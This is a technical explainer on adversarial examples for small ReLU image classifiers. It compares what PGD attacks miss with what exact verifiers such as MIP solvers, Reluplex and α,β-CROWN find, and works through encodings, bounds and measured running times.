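# Adversarial examples that PGD misses and exact verification finds on small ReLU networks

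## What PGD measures and what it leaves unknown

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an algorithm that searches for small changes to an image that make a neural network misclassify it. Researchers mostly use it to test networks, by running it on every image in a test set and reporting the share that the network still classifies correctly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established this use, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

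An adversarial example is a slightly changed image that the network misclassifies. If PGD finds one, that proves one exists for that image. If PGD finds none, one may still exist that it missed. On small networks, a complete verifier can determine whether one exists, though it is much slower than PGD. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) used a complete verifier and found that PGD had missed adversarial examples on every network they compared.

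### The network and the question

The networks are ReLU classifiers, which take an image as a list of pixel values and pass it through several layers of units. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. This last step is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The final layer omits it and produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's prediction. Images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that much of this research uses, have 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels, each between 0 and 1, and belong to ten classes. "Small" is a relative term, as two of the MNIST networks on which Tjeng and colleagues completed exact verification have 400 and about 4,800 ReLUs.

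Write $f_j(x)$ for the score of class $j$ on image $x$, and $y$ for the correct class. The margin is the correct class's lead over its closest rival:

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x)$$

A digit with a score of 7.1 for the right class and 6.4 for the runner-up has a margin of 0.7. A negative margin means misclassification.

By convention, a change to an image usually counts as small if the result stays within the perturbation ball of radius $\varepsilon$. This ball contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$ and all pixels stay in their valid range. It is a ball in the l-infinity norm, which measures distance by the largest change to any single pixel, so its geometric shape is a box. All 784 pixels may change at once. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a pixel of value 0.5 may take any value from 0.4 to 0.6, while a fully black pixel, with value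 0, can only increase to at most 0.1.

An image is robust if the margin stays positive at every point of its ball. Mądry and colleagues put almost the same question in terms of the loss $L$, the quantity that training pushes down and that rises as the network's probability for the correct class falls:

$$\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} L(f(x'), y)$$

This is called the inner maximisation problem because, in their account of robust training, it sits inside a minimisation over the network's weights. Solving it exactly is NP-hard (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*), so the running time of every known exact method can grow very rapidly with the size of the network.

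The point with the highest loss is not always an adversarial example, even when the ball contains one. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Suppose that at one point of the ball all ten classes nearly tie, with the correct one just ahead. The loss there is about log 10, or 2.3, and the network classifies the point correctly. At another point, one wrong class just beats the correct one and the other eight are far behind. The loss there is only about log 2, or 0.7, but the network misclassifies the point. An attack that maximised cross-entropy perfectly could therefore return the first point and miss the adversarial example. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, note that using the negative of the margin as the loss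 avoids this problem, because its maximum is positive whenever an adversarial example exists. PGD can use either loss.

### How PGD searches

PGD produces a sequence of images $x^0, x^1, x^2, \ldots$ by one repeated update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(f(x^t), y)\right)\right)$$

The starting image $x^0$ is normally a random point in the ball, not the original image. One reason, according to the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, is that a network trained against an attack that always starts from the same place can end up with a loss surface that is shallow exactly there and steep right next to it.

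The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. PGD uses only the signs of these numbers, so each pixel with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by the same step size $\alpha$. Within the ball, each pixel can change by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others, so if the loss were linear, moving every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its sign would raise the loss the most. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), does this in a single step from the original image. The loss of a ReLU network is not linear across the whole ball, so PGD takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

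The symbol $\Pi$ is projection back into the ball, which for a box is clipping. The earlier pixel has an original value of 0.5, and here $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.025$. If the pixel has reached 0.59 and the gradient is positive, the step moves it to 0.615 and the projection returns it to 0.60.

A restart repeats the whole procedure from a new random point, and the image counts as broken if any run ends in a misclassification. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) gives a typical current configuration for a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a clothing data set in MNIST's format. It uses 20 steps of a quarter of the radius each, with three restarts, and takes the worst result for each image. A pixel's value can move a total of five radii in one run, enough to cross its interval two and a half times, so the attack is unlikely to fail because it can't move far enough. It is more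 likely to get stuck near a local maximum, a point from which no small move raises the loss.

The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist perturbations of radius 0.3 shows how much these settings matter. It classified 98.8% of unperturbed test images correctly, 95.6% under FGSM, and 93.2% under one run of 40-step PGD. Accuracy fell to 91.8% with 100 steps, 90.4% with 40 steps and 20 restarts, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. The weights were the same throughout, so the differences came from the attacks alone. These results don't show how low accuracy could go under a stronger attack.

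### Two bounds on one number

All of these figures are upper bounds on the exact robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly everywhere in their perturbation ball. Adversarial error is one minus that share. It includes images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation, because the ball contains the original image.

When PGD finds an adversarial example, anyone can verify it by checking that every pixel is within bounds and that the network mislabels the perturbed image. Each image that PGD breaks therefore certainly counts toward the adversarial error, but an image that survives may or may not be robust. This makes PGD's result a lower bound on adversarial error, or equivalently an upper bound on robust accuracy.

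The bound on the other side comes from certificates. A certificate is a proof that a given image has no adversarial example within radius $\varepsilon$. Verifiers usually obtain one from a relaxation, an easier problem that allows every output the network can really produce on the ball and some that it cannot. If even this enlarged set contains no misclassification, the image is robust. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the offending output may be one of the spurious ones. Certificates can thus undercount robust images but never overcount them, and together with PGD they enclose the exact value, an interval that Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, also write out:

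$$\text{certified share} \;\le\; \text{exact robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{share that survives PGD}$$

On 100 test images, a network might misclassify 5 without any attack, and PGD might break another 20. If a verifier certifies 70 of the remaining 75, then 5 are undecided, with neither a successful attack nor a completed proof. Exact robust accuracy is then at least 70%, because 70 images have a proof, and at most 75%, because 25 have a known failure. Equivalently, the adversarial error is between 25% and 30%. Using PGD alone would give a robust accuracy of 75%, which is only the upper bound.

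Suppose a complete verifier then finds adversarial examples for 3 of the 5 undecided images and proves that the other 2 have none. The exact adversarial error is 28%, compared with the 25% that PGD found, and the 3-point difference is the attack gap. The gap is small as a share of the test set, but PGD failed on 3 of the 23 correctly classified images that had an adversarial example nearby, or about one in eight. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but they can give very different impressions of the same attack.

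Without the complete verifier, we would know only that the gap is between 0 and 5 points. On real networks, the undecided share can be much larger. In an MNIST example from Maleki and colleagues, two incomplete verifiers together certify 36% of the images, while the upper bound on robust accuracy is 48%. The 12-point difference could come from missed attacks, loose proofs, or any mix of the two.

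A failed attack also does not guarantee, in general, that the chance of error is low. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states as a proposition that, for some models and specifications, an attack reports "safe" with probability arbitrarily close to 1 even though the property is false. A failed attack is evidence of safety only under some assumption about coverage, for instance that any counterexamples fill at least a certain fraction of the search space.

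### The case for trusting PGD

Mądry and colleagues argued from experiments that PGD does well enough anyway. They conjectured that an attack which uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input (a first-order attack) will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD does. As evidence, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs). The runs ended at many different local maxima with very similar loss values and no outliers. Networks they trained against PGD also withstood the other attacks they tried.

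Madry et al. wrote that their exploration does not rule out "some isolated maxima with much larger function value" and suggests only that first-order methods have trouble finding them. If the starting points that lead to a better maximum fill one millionth of the ball, 100,000 random starts will all miss them about 90% of the time. In 784 dimensions, a region that small can still be almost as wide as the ball. A box with sides 2% shorter than the ball's fills only about a ten-millionth of it.

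Another difficulty is that the conjecture concerns loss values, whereas robust accuracy depends on the sign of the margin. Suppose that every PGD run on an image ends with a margin between 0.1 and 0.3, but another point in the ball has a margin of −0.05. That point would not count as a significantly better maximum, but it is still an adversarial example that PGD missed. The conjecture could therefore be true as stated even if the attack gap is well above zero.

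Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD is about as good as any first-order attack. This is easily confused with the stronger claim that PGD finds the true worst case in the ball, or at least an adversarial example whenever one exists. They defended the weaker claim by analogy with cryptography, which also promises security only against adversaries with limited computing power. The analogy is reasonable for large networks, where an attacker has little besides gradients to use. It is less reassuring for a network of 400 ReLUs, on which an attacker can run the exact solver too.

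Exact verification tests the claim about the worst case directly, because each adversarial example that a complete verifier finds after PGD has failed is a counterexample. These examples don't refute the claim about first-order attacks, because the verifier is not a first-order attack. Refuting that claim requires a better attack that also uses gradients, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019) offered a candidate in *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*. They repeated the experiment with 100,000 random starts on two MNIST images. PGD found no adversarial example on either image, and its losses clustered as in the original experiment. When they moved each starting point towards a more promising region before running the same PGD, more than 50,000 of the 100,000 starts led to an adversarial example.

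They had picked the two images because PGD failed on them and their own attack did not, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such images are. Their attack also may not be first-order in the intended sense. It follows gradients of bounds on the network's output over a whole region, which carry information that the gradient of the loss at a single point lacks. Still, the result seriously weakens the original evidence, because it shows that losses can be tightly clustered over 100,000 restarts even when adversarial examples are easy to reach from somewhere else.

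### Two ways to train a robust network

Researchers have measured PGD's misses on two kinds of robust network, both trained using approximations to the inner maximisation problem. Ideally, training would minimise the worst-case loss over each training image's ball, but computing that loss exactly at every step is far too slow. Adversarial training instead uses the loss at the perturbed image that PGD finds, which can be too low but never too high. In the tutorial's demonstration, PGD at radius 0.1 raised the error of an ordinary small MNIST network to 71%. After adversarial training, the error under the same attack was only 2.8%, though the tutorial warns that a network trained against one attack will easily do well against that attack. Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which it gets from a relaxation. The fastest relaxation, interval bound propagation, passes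 a lower and an upper limit for every unit through the layers, and it works best for this purpose even though its bounds are loose.

According to De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, adversarially trained networks resist the attacks used in training well but can't be certified in reasonable time, while networks trained purely on bounds are easy to certify but less accurate on ordinary images. The best current methods combine the two approaches. Kaulen and colleagues describe one of them, MTL-IBP, as minimising $\alpha L_{\text{ver}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{adv}}$, where $L_{\text{ver}}$ is the provable bound on the loss, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss under attack, and $\alpha$ is now a mixing weight between 0 and 1, not a step size. The robust networks that Tjeng and colleagues examined predate these combined methods, and each was trained either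 adversarially or on bounds.

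## How an exact solver finds the worst-case perturbation

The weighted sums in a ReLU network would be easy to analyse on their own. Linear programming (LP), the standard method for minimising a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities, can handle thousands of these constraints. The ReLUs make the problem hard. Each one is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, outputting zero. The activation pattern is the list of which ReLUs are on. Wherever the pattern stays the same, the network is linear, and an LP solver can find the lowest margin exactly.

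A verifier could in principle solve one linear program for every pattern, but 121 ReLUs that might be on or off allow up to $2^{121}$ patterns (about $3 \times 10^{36}$). A usable method has to rule out enormous numbers of them at once.

### Writing a ReLU as inequalities

A ReLU takes a weighted sum $z$ as input and outputs $h = \max(0, z)$. Suppose the verifier already has bounds $l \le z \le u$ that hold throughout the perturbation ball. If $u \le 0$, the ReLU is off everywhere in the ball and $h = 0$. If $l \ge 0$, it is on everywhere in the ball and $h = z$. In both cases the ReLU is called stable, and one linear equation describes it.

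An unstable ReLU has $l < 0 < u$. For each of these, Tjeng and colleagues introduce a variable $a$ that can only be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

$$h \le z - l(1-a), \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u \cdot a, \qquad h \ge 0$$

When $a = 0$, $h \le u \cdot a$ becomes $h \le 0$, which together with $h \ge 0$ gives $h = 0$. Then $h \ge z$ gives $z \le 0$, as it should for a ReLU that is off. The remaining inequality, $h \le z - l$, has no effect because $z$ never falls below $l$.

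With $a = 1$, the inequalities $h \le z$ and $h \ge z$ give $h = z$, so $h \ge 0$ means that $z$ is at least 0. The inequality $h \le u$ has no effect, because $z$ never exceeds $u$. So the two values of $a$ reproduce the two states of the ReLU exactly. For instance, if $l = -2$, $u = 3$ and $z = 1$, then $a = 0$ would require $h$ to be both at most 0 and at least 1, which is impossible, so $a$ must be 1 and $h = 1$.

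### The whole problem for one image

A problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers is a mixed-integer program (MIP), and general-purpose solvers for such programs have existed for decades. To test an image $x$ of class $y$ at radius $\varepsilon$, the solver looks for a perturbed image $x'$ that meets all of these conditions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\max(0,\, x_i - \varepsilon) \le x'_i \le \min(1,\, x_i + \varepsilon) && \text{for every pixel } i \\
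&z^{(k)} = W^{(k)} h^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \quad h^{(0)} = x' && \text{for every layer } k \\
&h = 0, \;\; h = z, \;\text{ or the four inequalities with } a \in \{0,1\} && \text{for every ReLU} \\
&f_j(x') > f_y(x') && \text{for some wrong class } j
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $W^{(k)}$ and $b^{(k)}$ are the weights and biases of layer $k$, and the last layer's $z$ values are the class scores $f_j$. If the solver finds a solution, $x'$ is an adversarial example, and if it proves that none exists, the proof is a certificate.

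The last condition is not a linear constraint, because it has to hold only for some wrong class. Tjeng and colleagues first drop every class whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another class. They then express the highest wrong score with extra 0/1 variables, one for each remaining wrong class. Verifiers can also treat each wrong class separately, minimise $f_y - f_j$ over the ball, and check the sign of the result. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, add the comparison to the network as extra final layers, so that the network has a single output and the verifier checks whether that output can go below zero.

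In another version of the problem, the radius is not given and the solver finds the minimum distortion, which is the distance from the image to its nearest adversarial example:

$$\min_{x',\,\delta} \; \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad -\delta \le x'_i - x_i \le \delta, \quad 0 \le x'_i \le 1$$

The conditions on the layers, the ReLUs and the wrong class stay the same. If the minimum distortion is 0.12, the image is robust at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ but not at $\varepsilon = 0.15$, so this one value determines whether the image is robust at any radius. Finding it usually takes more work than checking a single radius because, with no radius fixed in advance, the limits $l$ and $u$ must hold over a larger set of images, which makes more ReLUs unstable.

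### Computing the bounds

The encoding is correct for any valid $l$ and $u$, however loose, but the running time depends heavily on how tight they are. The fastest way to compute them is interval arithmetic. It finds the lowest possible value of a weighted sum by setting each input with a positive weight to its lower limit and each input with a negative weight to its upper limit. If $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and $h_2$ between 0 and 2, then $z = 2h_1 - 3h_2 + 1$ lies between −5 and 3.

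These limits are exact for the first layer because the pixels vary independently, but they can be far too wide in later layers. For example, if two units both compute $\max(0, x)$ for the same pixel $x$, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats the two units as unrelated and returns a range from −1 to 1.

LP gives tighter limits, because it takes all the earlier layers into account together. The verifier lets each $a$ take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the mixed-integer program into a linear one, and then minimises and maximises $z$. Eliminating $a$ from the four inequalities shows what this relaxation allows:

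$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

On a graph of $h$ against $z$, these conditions enclose a triangle with corners at $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The ReLU itself follows the two lower sides. The relaxation also allows points in the interior and on the upper side, so its limits are safe but may be wider than necessary.

Solving up to two linear programs per unit is slow when there are thousands of units. Tjeng and colleagues therefore use interval arithmetic first and solve linear programs only for the ReLUs that it does not show to be stable. Once a ReLU is known to be stable, a tighter limit would change nothing.

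They measured how much time these steps save on an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs and certified training, at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The full method took an average of 3.52 seconds per image, with 3.44 seconds spent computing bounds and 0.08 searching. Using LP for every bound from the start raised the total to 7.77 seconds. When they computed the bounds for all valid images instead of for the ball around one image, the total rose to 58 seconds, plus about an hour spent once on bounds that every image could share.

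Using symmetric limits had the largest effect. Several earlier mixed-integer verifiers did this, replacing $l$ and $u$ with $-M$ and $M$, where $M$ is the larger of $-l$ and $u$. With that change, the mean time rose to 4,598 seconds, and the solver ran out of time on 3% of the images. Much of the slowdown comes from the looser triangle relaxation. For a ReLU with $l = -0.1$ and $u = 2$, the relaxation allows an output of at most 0.095 when $z = 0$. With limits of −2 and 2, it allows an output of up to 1, and this slack carries over into the bounds for every later layer.

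With the tight bounds, on average only about 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs were unstable. Around 1,550 were always on and 3,130 always off. For more than 95% of the images, the solver reached its answer without trying both values of any 0/1 variable. But this network is a favourable case, because certified training had already pushed it towards tight bounds.

### Branch and bound

For the remaining images, the relaxation alone is inconclusive and the solver has to search. The method is branch and bound, which mixed-integer solvers use internally and which most specialised verifiers implement themselves. It works as follows for one wrong class at a time, so that the margin is simply $f_y - f_j$:

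1. Replace every unstable ReLU with its triangle and minimise the margin by LP. The result is a lower bound on the real margin over the region, which at the start is the whole ball.
2. If the bound is positive, the region contains no adversarial example, so discard it.
3. Otherwise, take the image at which the LP reached its minimum and run it through the real network. If the network misclassifies it, stop: this is an adversarial example.
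4. If the network classifies it correctly, choose an unstable ReLU and split the region into the part where $z \le 0$ and the part where $z \ge 0$. That ReLU is linear in each part, so its triangle disappears and the relaxation becomes tighter.
5. Repeat the procedure on each part until an adversarial example turns up or no part is left.

If no part is left, the image is robust, because the parts cover the ball and the solver has proved that each contains no adversarial example. The search must end because each split fixes one ReLU as active or inactive, and there are finitely many ReLUs. Once every ReLU in a part is fixed, the relaxation matches the real network there and the LP result is exact. In the worst case the search visits every activation pattern, but it usually discards a part after a few splits, along with every pattern in it.

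Verifiers differ mainly in how they compute bounds, which region they examine next, and where they split it. Bunel and colleagues split the ReLU that a rough formula predicts will improve the bound most, and one backward pass through the network scores all the candidates. A verifier can instead split the range of an input. On networks with five inputs from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, their version of input splitting settled 98% of 188 verification problems within an hour each. With 784 pixels, halving one pixel's range changes very little, and splitting ReLUs works better.

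The order in which a verifier splits regions also matters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, point out that verifiers typically split the region with the worst bound first. This makes the search wide and shallow, which suits proofs but is slow to reach an adversarial example. They reversed these priorities to build an attack, which is covered later with the other stronger attacks.

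### A certificate worked by hand

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show the whole procedure. Let the input $x$ range over $[-1, 1]$, and let the margin be

$$m(x) = 0.3 + p - q, \qquad p = \max(0, x), \qquad q = \max(0, x - 0.2)$$

Interval arithmetic puts $p$ between 0 and 1 and $q$ between 0 and 0.8. The lower bound on the margin is therefore $0.3 + 0 - 0.8 = -0.5$, which does not rule out an adversarial example.

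The triangle relaxation does better. The margin is lowest when $p$ is small and $q$ is large. The relaxation keeps $p$ at or above $\max(0, x)$. The weighted sum entering $q$ is $x - 0.2$, which lies between $l = -1.2$ and $u = 0.8$, so the top of its triangle is

$$q \le \frac{0.8\,(x - 0.2 + 1.2)}{0.8 + 1.2} = 0.4\,(x + 1)$$

The relaxed margin is therefore $0.3 + \max(0, x) - 0.4(x+1)$, which is lowest at $x = 0$, where it equals −0.1. This bound is still negative, so it doesn't prove robustness either. But $x = 0$ is not an adversarial example, because the real network has a margin of 0.3 there. The relaxed margin is lower because it uses $q = 0.4$, when the real value is 0. This false solution sets $a = 0.5$, which the relaxation allows but the mixed-integer program does not.

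The solver now splits on $q$. Where $x \le 0.2$, $q$ is off and the margin is $0.3 + p$, which is at least 0.3. Where $x \ge 0.2$, $q$ is on and equals $x - 0.2$, while $p$ equals $x$, so the margin is exactly 0.5. Both minima are positive and no region is left to check, so the network is robust on the whole interval, and its lowest margin is 0.3.

The choice of which ReLU to split matters even in this example. If the verifier splits on $p$ instead and keeps the old limits for $q$, the split does not help, because both halves include $x = 0$, where the relaxed margin is still −0.1. If the verifier recomputes the limits in each half, the same split succeeds. For $x \le 0$, $q is stable and off, and the margin is 0.3. For $x \ge 0$, the new limits for $x - 0.2$ are −0.2 and 0.8, which lower the top of the triangle to $0.8x$, and the margin is at least $0.3 + 0.2x$. Recomputing limits after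 every split reduces the number of splits needed but makes each one take longer, and Bunel and colleagues found that the best balance depends on the network.

The same example shows how branch and bound finds an adversarial example. If the constant were −0.1 instead of 0.3, the relaxation would still be lowest at $x = 0$, but the real margin there would be −0.1. This makes $x = 0$ an adversarial example, which the verifier would find before making any split.

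### Reluplex and binary search

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), an early and influential complete verifier, extends the simplex method, a classic LP algorithm that starts from values that violate some of the constraints and fixes these violations one at a time. Reluplex gives every ReLU separate variables for its input and output, whose values temporarily don't have to match. It first repairs the linear constraints, then changes the input or output of a ReLU whose two values don't match. This may break a linear constraint again, so it repeats these repairs as needed. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a ReLU only after it has repaired that ReLU five times.

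Many ReLUs never need a split. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the collision-avoidance networks mentioned above, which have 300 ReLUs each. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often tightened the bounds enough to make all the others stable. Reluplex solved each of eight simple queries about two of these networks in at most 93 seconds. The general-purpose solver Gurobi solved three of them and failed to finish the other five in four hours.

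This comparison did not settle which approach is better, because a general solver's performance depends heavily on how the problem is formulated. Tjeng and colleagues also used Gurobi, with their tight bounds, and computed minimum distortions on small MNIST networks roughly 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. They took the Reluplex times from another team's paper, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but hardware differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 100.

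Reluplex determines whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed radius of an image. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used it in a binary search to find the minimum distortion. Their lower limit was zero, and their upper limit was the distance from the image to an adversarial example found by a gradient attack. They ran Reluplex at a radius between the two. If it found an adversarial example, they lowered the upper limit, and if it proved that there was none, they raised the lower limit. They stopped when the limits were less than 0.001 apart. From a starting distance of 0.06, this takes six runs if each run halves the gap. Each run took a lot of computation, and the network had fewer than 100 hidden units.

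### Bound propagation on GPUs

LP solvers run mainly on ordinary processors and are hard to speed up on the graphics processors (GPUs) that train neural networks, so the fastest current verifiers avoid them for most of the computation. They use a method called CROWN, which replaces the triangle of each unstable ReLU with two straight lines. The upper line is the top of the triangle, and the lower line is $h \ge \alpha z$, where the slope $\alpha$ (unrelated to PGD's step size) can be anything from 0 to 1. The verifier starts at the margin and substitutes these lines backwards, layer by layer, until it has a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the real margin. Minimising this function over the ball is easy, because each pixel can be set to whichever end of its range lowers the sum.

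In the worked example, putting $p \ge \alpha x$ and $q \le 0.4(x+1)$ into the margin gives

$$m(x) \ge -0.1 + (\alpha - 0.4)\,x \ge -0.1 - |\alpha - 0.4|$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the bound is −0.5, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is −0.7. With $\alpha = 0.4$ it is −0.1, the same as the LP bound. The verifier can find good slopes by gradient ascent, as in α-CROWN. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop the ascent at any time and the proof stays sound.

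After a split, the final minimisation still runs over the entire ball and ignores the condition that defines the region. Take the half of the example with $x \ge 0$, where $p = x$, and keep the old limits for $q$. The lower bound is then the function $-0.1 + 0.6x$, whose minimum over the ball is −0.7, at $x = -1$, which is outside the region. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solves this by subtracting $\beta x$ from the function, for some $\beta \ge 0$. Since $x$ is never negative inside the region, the subtraction can only lower the function there, so the bound stays valid. With $\beta = 0.6$, the $x$ term cancels and the minimum rises to −0.1, which again matches LP. In a real network, each split ReLU has its own $\beta$, and the verifier adjusts all of them together with the slopes.

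The same multipliers make the search complete. Some combinations of splits match no input. In the example, $p$ cannot be off while $q$ is on, because $p$ is off only for $x \le 0$ and $q$ is on only for $x \ge 0.2$. Plain CROWN cannot detect this and may keep a negative bound for an empty region forever. With the multipliers, the bound for an empty region can rise without limit, so the verifier eventually discards the region.

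Each of these bounds is no better than the one LP can achieve with the same limits on the hidden units, but it takes far less computation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared verifiers on 100 robustness questions about a CIFAR-10 network, allowing an hour for each. An LP-based branch and bound took 2,368 seconds on average, explored about 1,000 branches per question and ran out of time on 36% of them. A mixed-integer solver ran out of time on 68%. Their own verifier averaged 118 seconds and about 208,000 branches per question, and left 3% unfinished.

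The verifier that grew out of this work, α,β-CROWN, remains the leading one. It placed first among 13 tools in the 2026 competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), it can process tens of thousands of regions at once on one GPU. Later additions include cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that remove false solutions from the relaxation. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN still uses the mixed-integer encoding on smaller networks, with limits $l$ and $u$ from α-CROWN.

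### Worst cases and actual running times

The NP-hardness of verification goes back to Katz and colleagues. They argued that the problem is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof turns a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, into a network. In 3-SAT, the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

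$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its three terms is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0. The output is the sum of these results over $n$ clauses, so it equals $n$ only when every clause holds. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether the output can reach $n$ could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in this proof. One gap concerned the inputs, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added ReLUs to keep each input near 0 or 1, but their published condition also accepts 0.5. They also had not shown that a solution can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange avoided this problem by treating the activation pattern, instead of the input, as the solution to check. Given the right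 pattern, LP finds a matching input in polynomial time.

The theorem itself still holds, even for simple architectures. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that it is NP-complete for networks whose layers are only four units wide, if they can be arbitrarily deep. However, Sälzer and Lange's repaired proof implies that the problem takes only polynomial time for any fixed number of ReLUs, because the number of patterns is then fixed too. A stable ReLU adds no patterns, so for a particular image only the number of unstable ReLUs matters.

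Measured running times broadly agree. Tjeng and colleagues report these averages for MNIST networks at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. In the convolutional networks, each unit in the early layers takes input from a small patch of the image.

| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Classes ruled out by bounds | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 200 | adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
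| One hidden layer of 500 | certified | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 |
| Small convolutional | certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional | adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 |
| Large convolutional | certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the adversarially trained one has more than four times as many unstable ReLUs and takes almost 40 times as long to verify. The network with 48,064 ReLUs takes about a seventh as long as the one with 500. Those two have nearly the same number of unstable ReLUs, so that number doesn't explain the difference. One likely factor is that bounds alone rule out about seven classes on the large network and none on the small one, so the solver has many more comparisons to make on the small network.

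The number of unstable ReLUs therefore predicts solve time better than total size does, but imperfectly. A CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs had about 1,900 unstable ReLUs per image, far more than any network in the table, yet took only 15 seconds on average.

Setting small weights to zero can also speed up the solver. In the network with 500 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues did this to the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's. The mean time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, while the error on unperturbed images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. They suggest that zeroing weights makes the program smaller and numerically easier to solve.

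The solving time also depends strongly on the radius, because more of the weighted sums can change sign within a larger ball. For one input to a collision-avoidance network, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove robustness at a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, or about four hours, at 0.1.

Averages also hide large differences between images. On the adversarially trained convolutional network, at least half of the images needed no branching, but the solver had to solve more than 20,000 linear programs for each of the hardest 1%. Tjeng and colleagues stopped the solver after 1,200 seconds on each image, so the averages in the table are too low for networks with many hard images. On the network with 500 ReLUs, 16% of the images reached this limit. Such an image remains undecided unless the solver has already found an adversarial example.

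## How far gradient attacks overshoot the nearest adversarial example

An exact solver can show how far an attack overshoots on a single image. If the nearest adversarial example is 0.040 away and the closest one the attack finds is 0.050 away, the attack has overshot by 25%. Carlini and colleagues measured this overshoot for a gradient attack on a very small network and interpreted the result as favorable to gradient attacks in general.

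### Ninety searches on a network of 72 units

Carlini and colleagues used a fully connected MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 24 units each, which classified 97% of test images correctly. They also trained a second version adversarially. For each of ten test images, they searched for the nearest perturbed version that the network would classify as each of the nine wrong digits, which made 90 searches per network. Each search started from an adversarial example found by a gradient attack, then used Reluplex in a binary search for closer ones.

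The gradient attack was the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, not PGD. Both follow gradients over many steps, but PGD raises the loss inside a ball of fixed radius, while CW tries to make the distance itself small. For a target digit $t$, it minimises

$$d(x, x') + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} f_i(x') - f_t(x'),\; 0\right)$$

The first term is the distance between the original and the perturbed image. The second is positive until $t$ has the highest score and zero from then on. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two. In l-infinity distance, the results were:

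| Network | Searches | Mean CW distance | Mean distance after Reluplex | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38 finished | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary training | all 90 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 6.0% |
| Adversarial training | 81 finished | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial training | all 90 | 0.219 | 0.203 | 10.6% |

Among the finished searches, the mean improvement was 11.6% on both networks. This is the average of the percentages for individual searches, which is why it is larger than the roughly 9% calculated from the mean distances. Carlini and colleagues conclude that CW comes within about 12% of the optimum.

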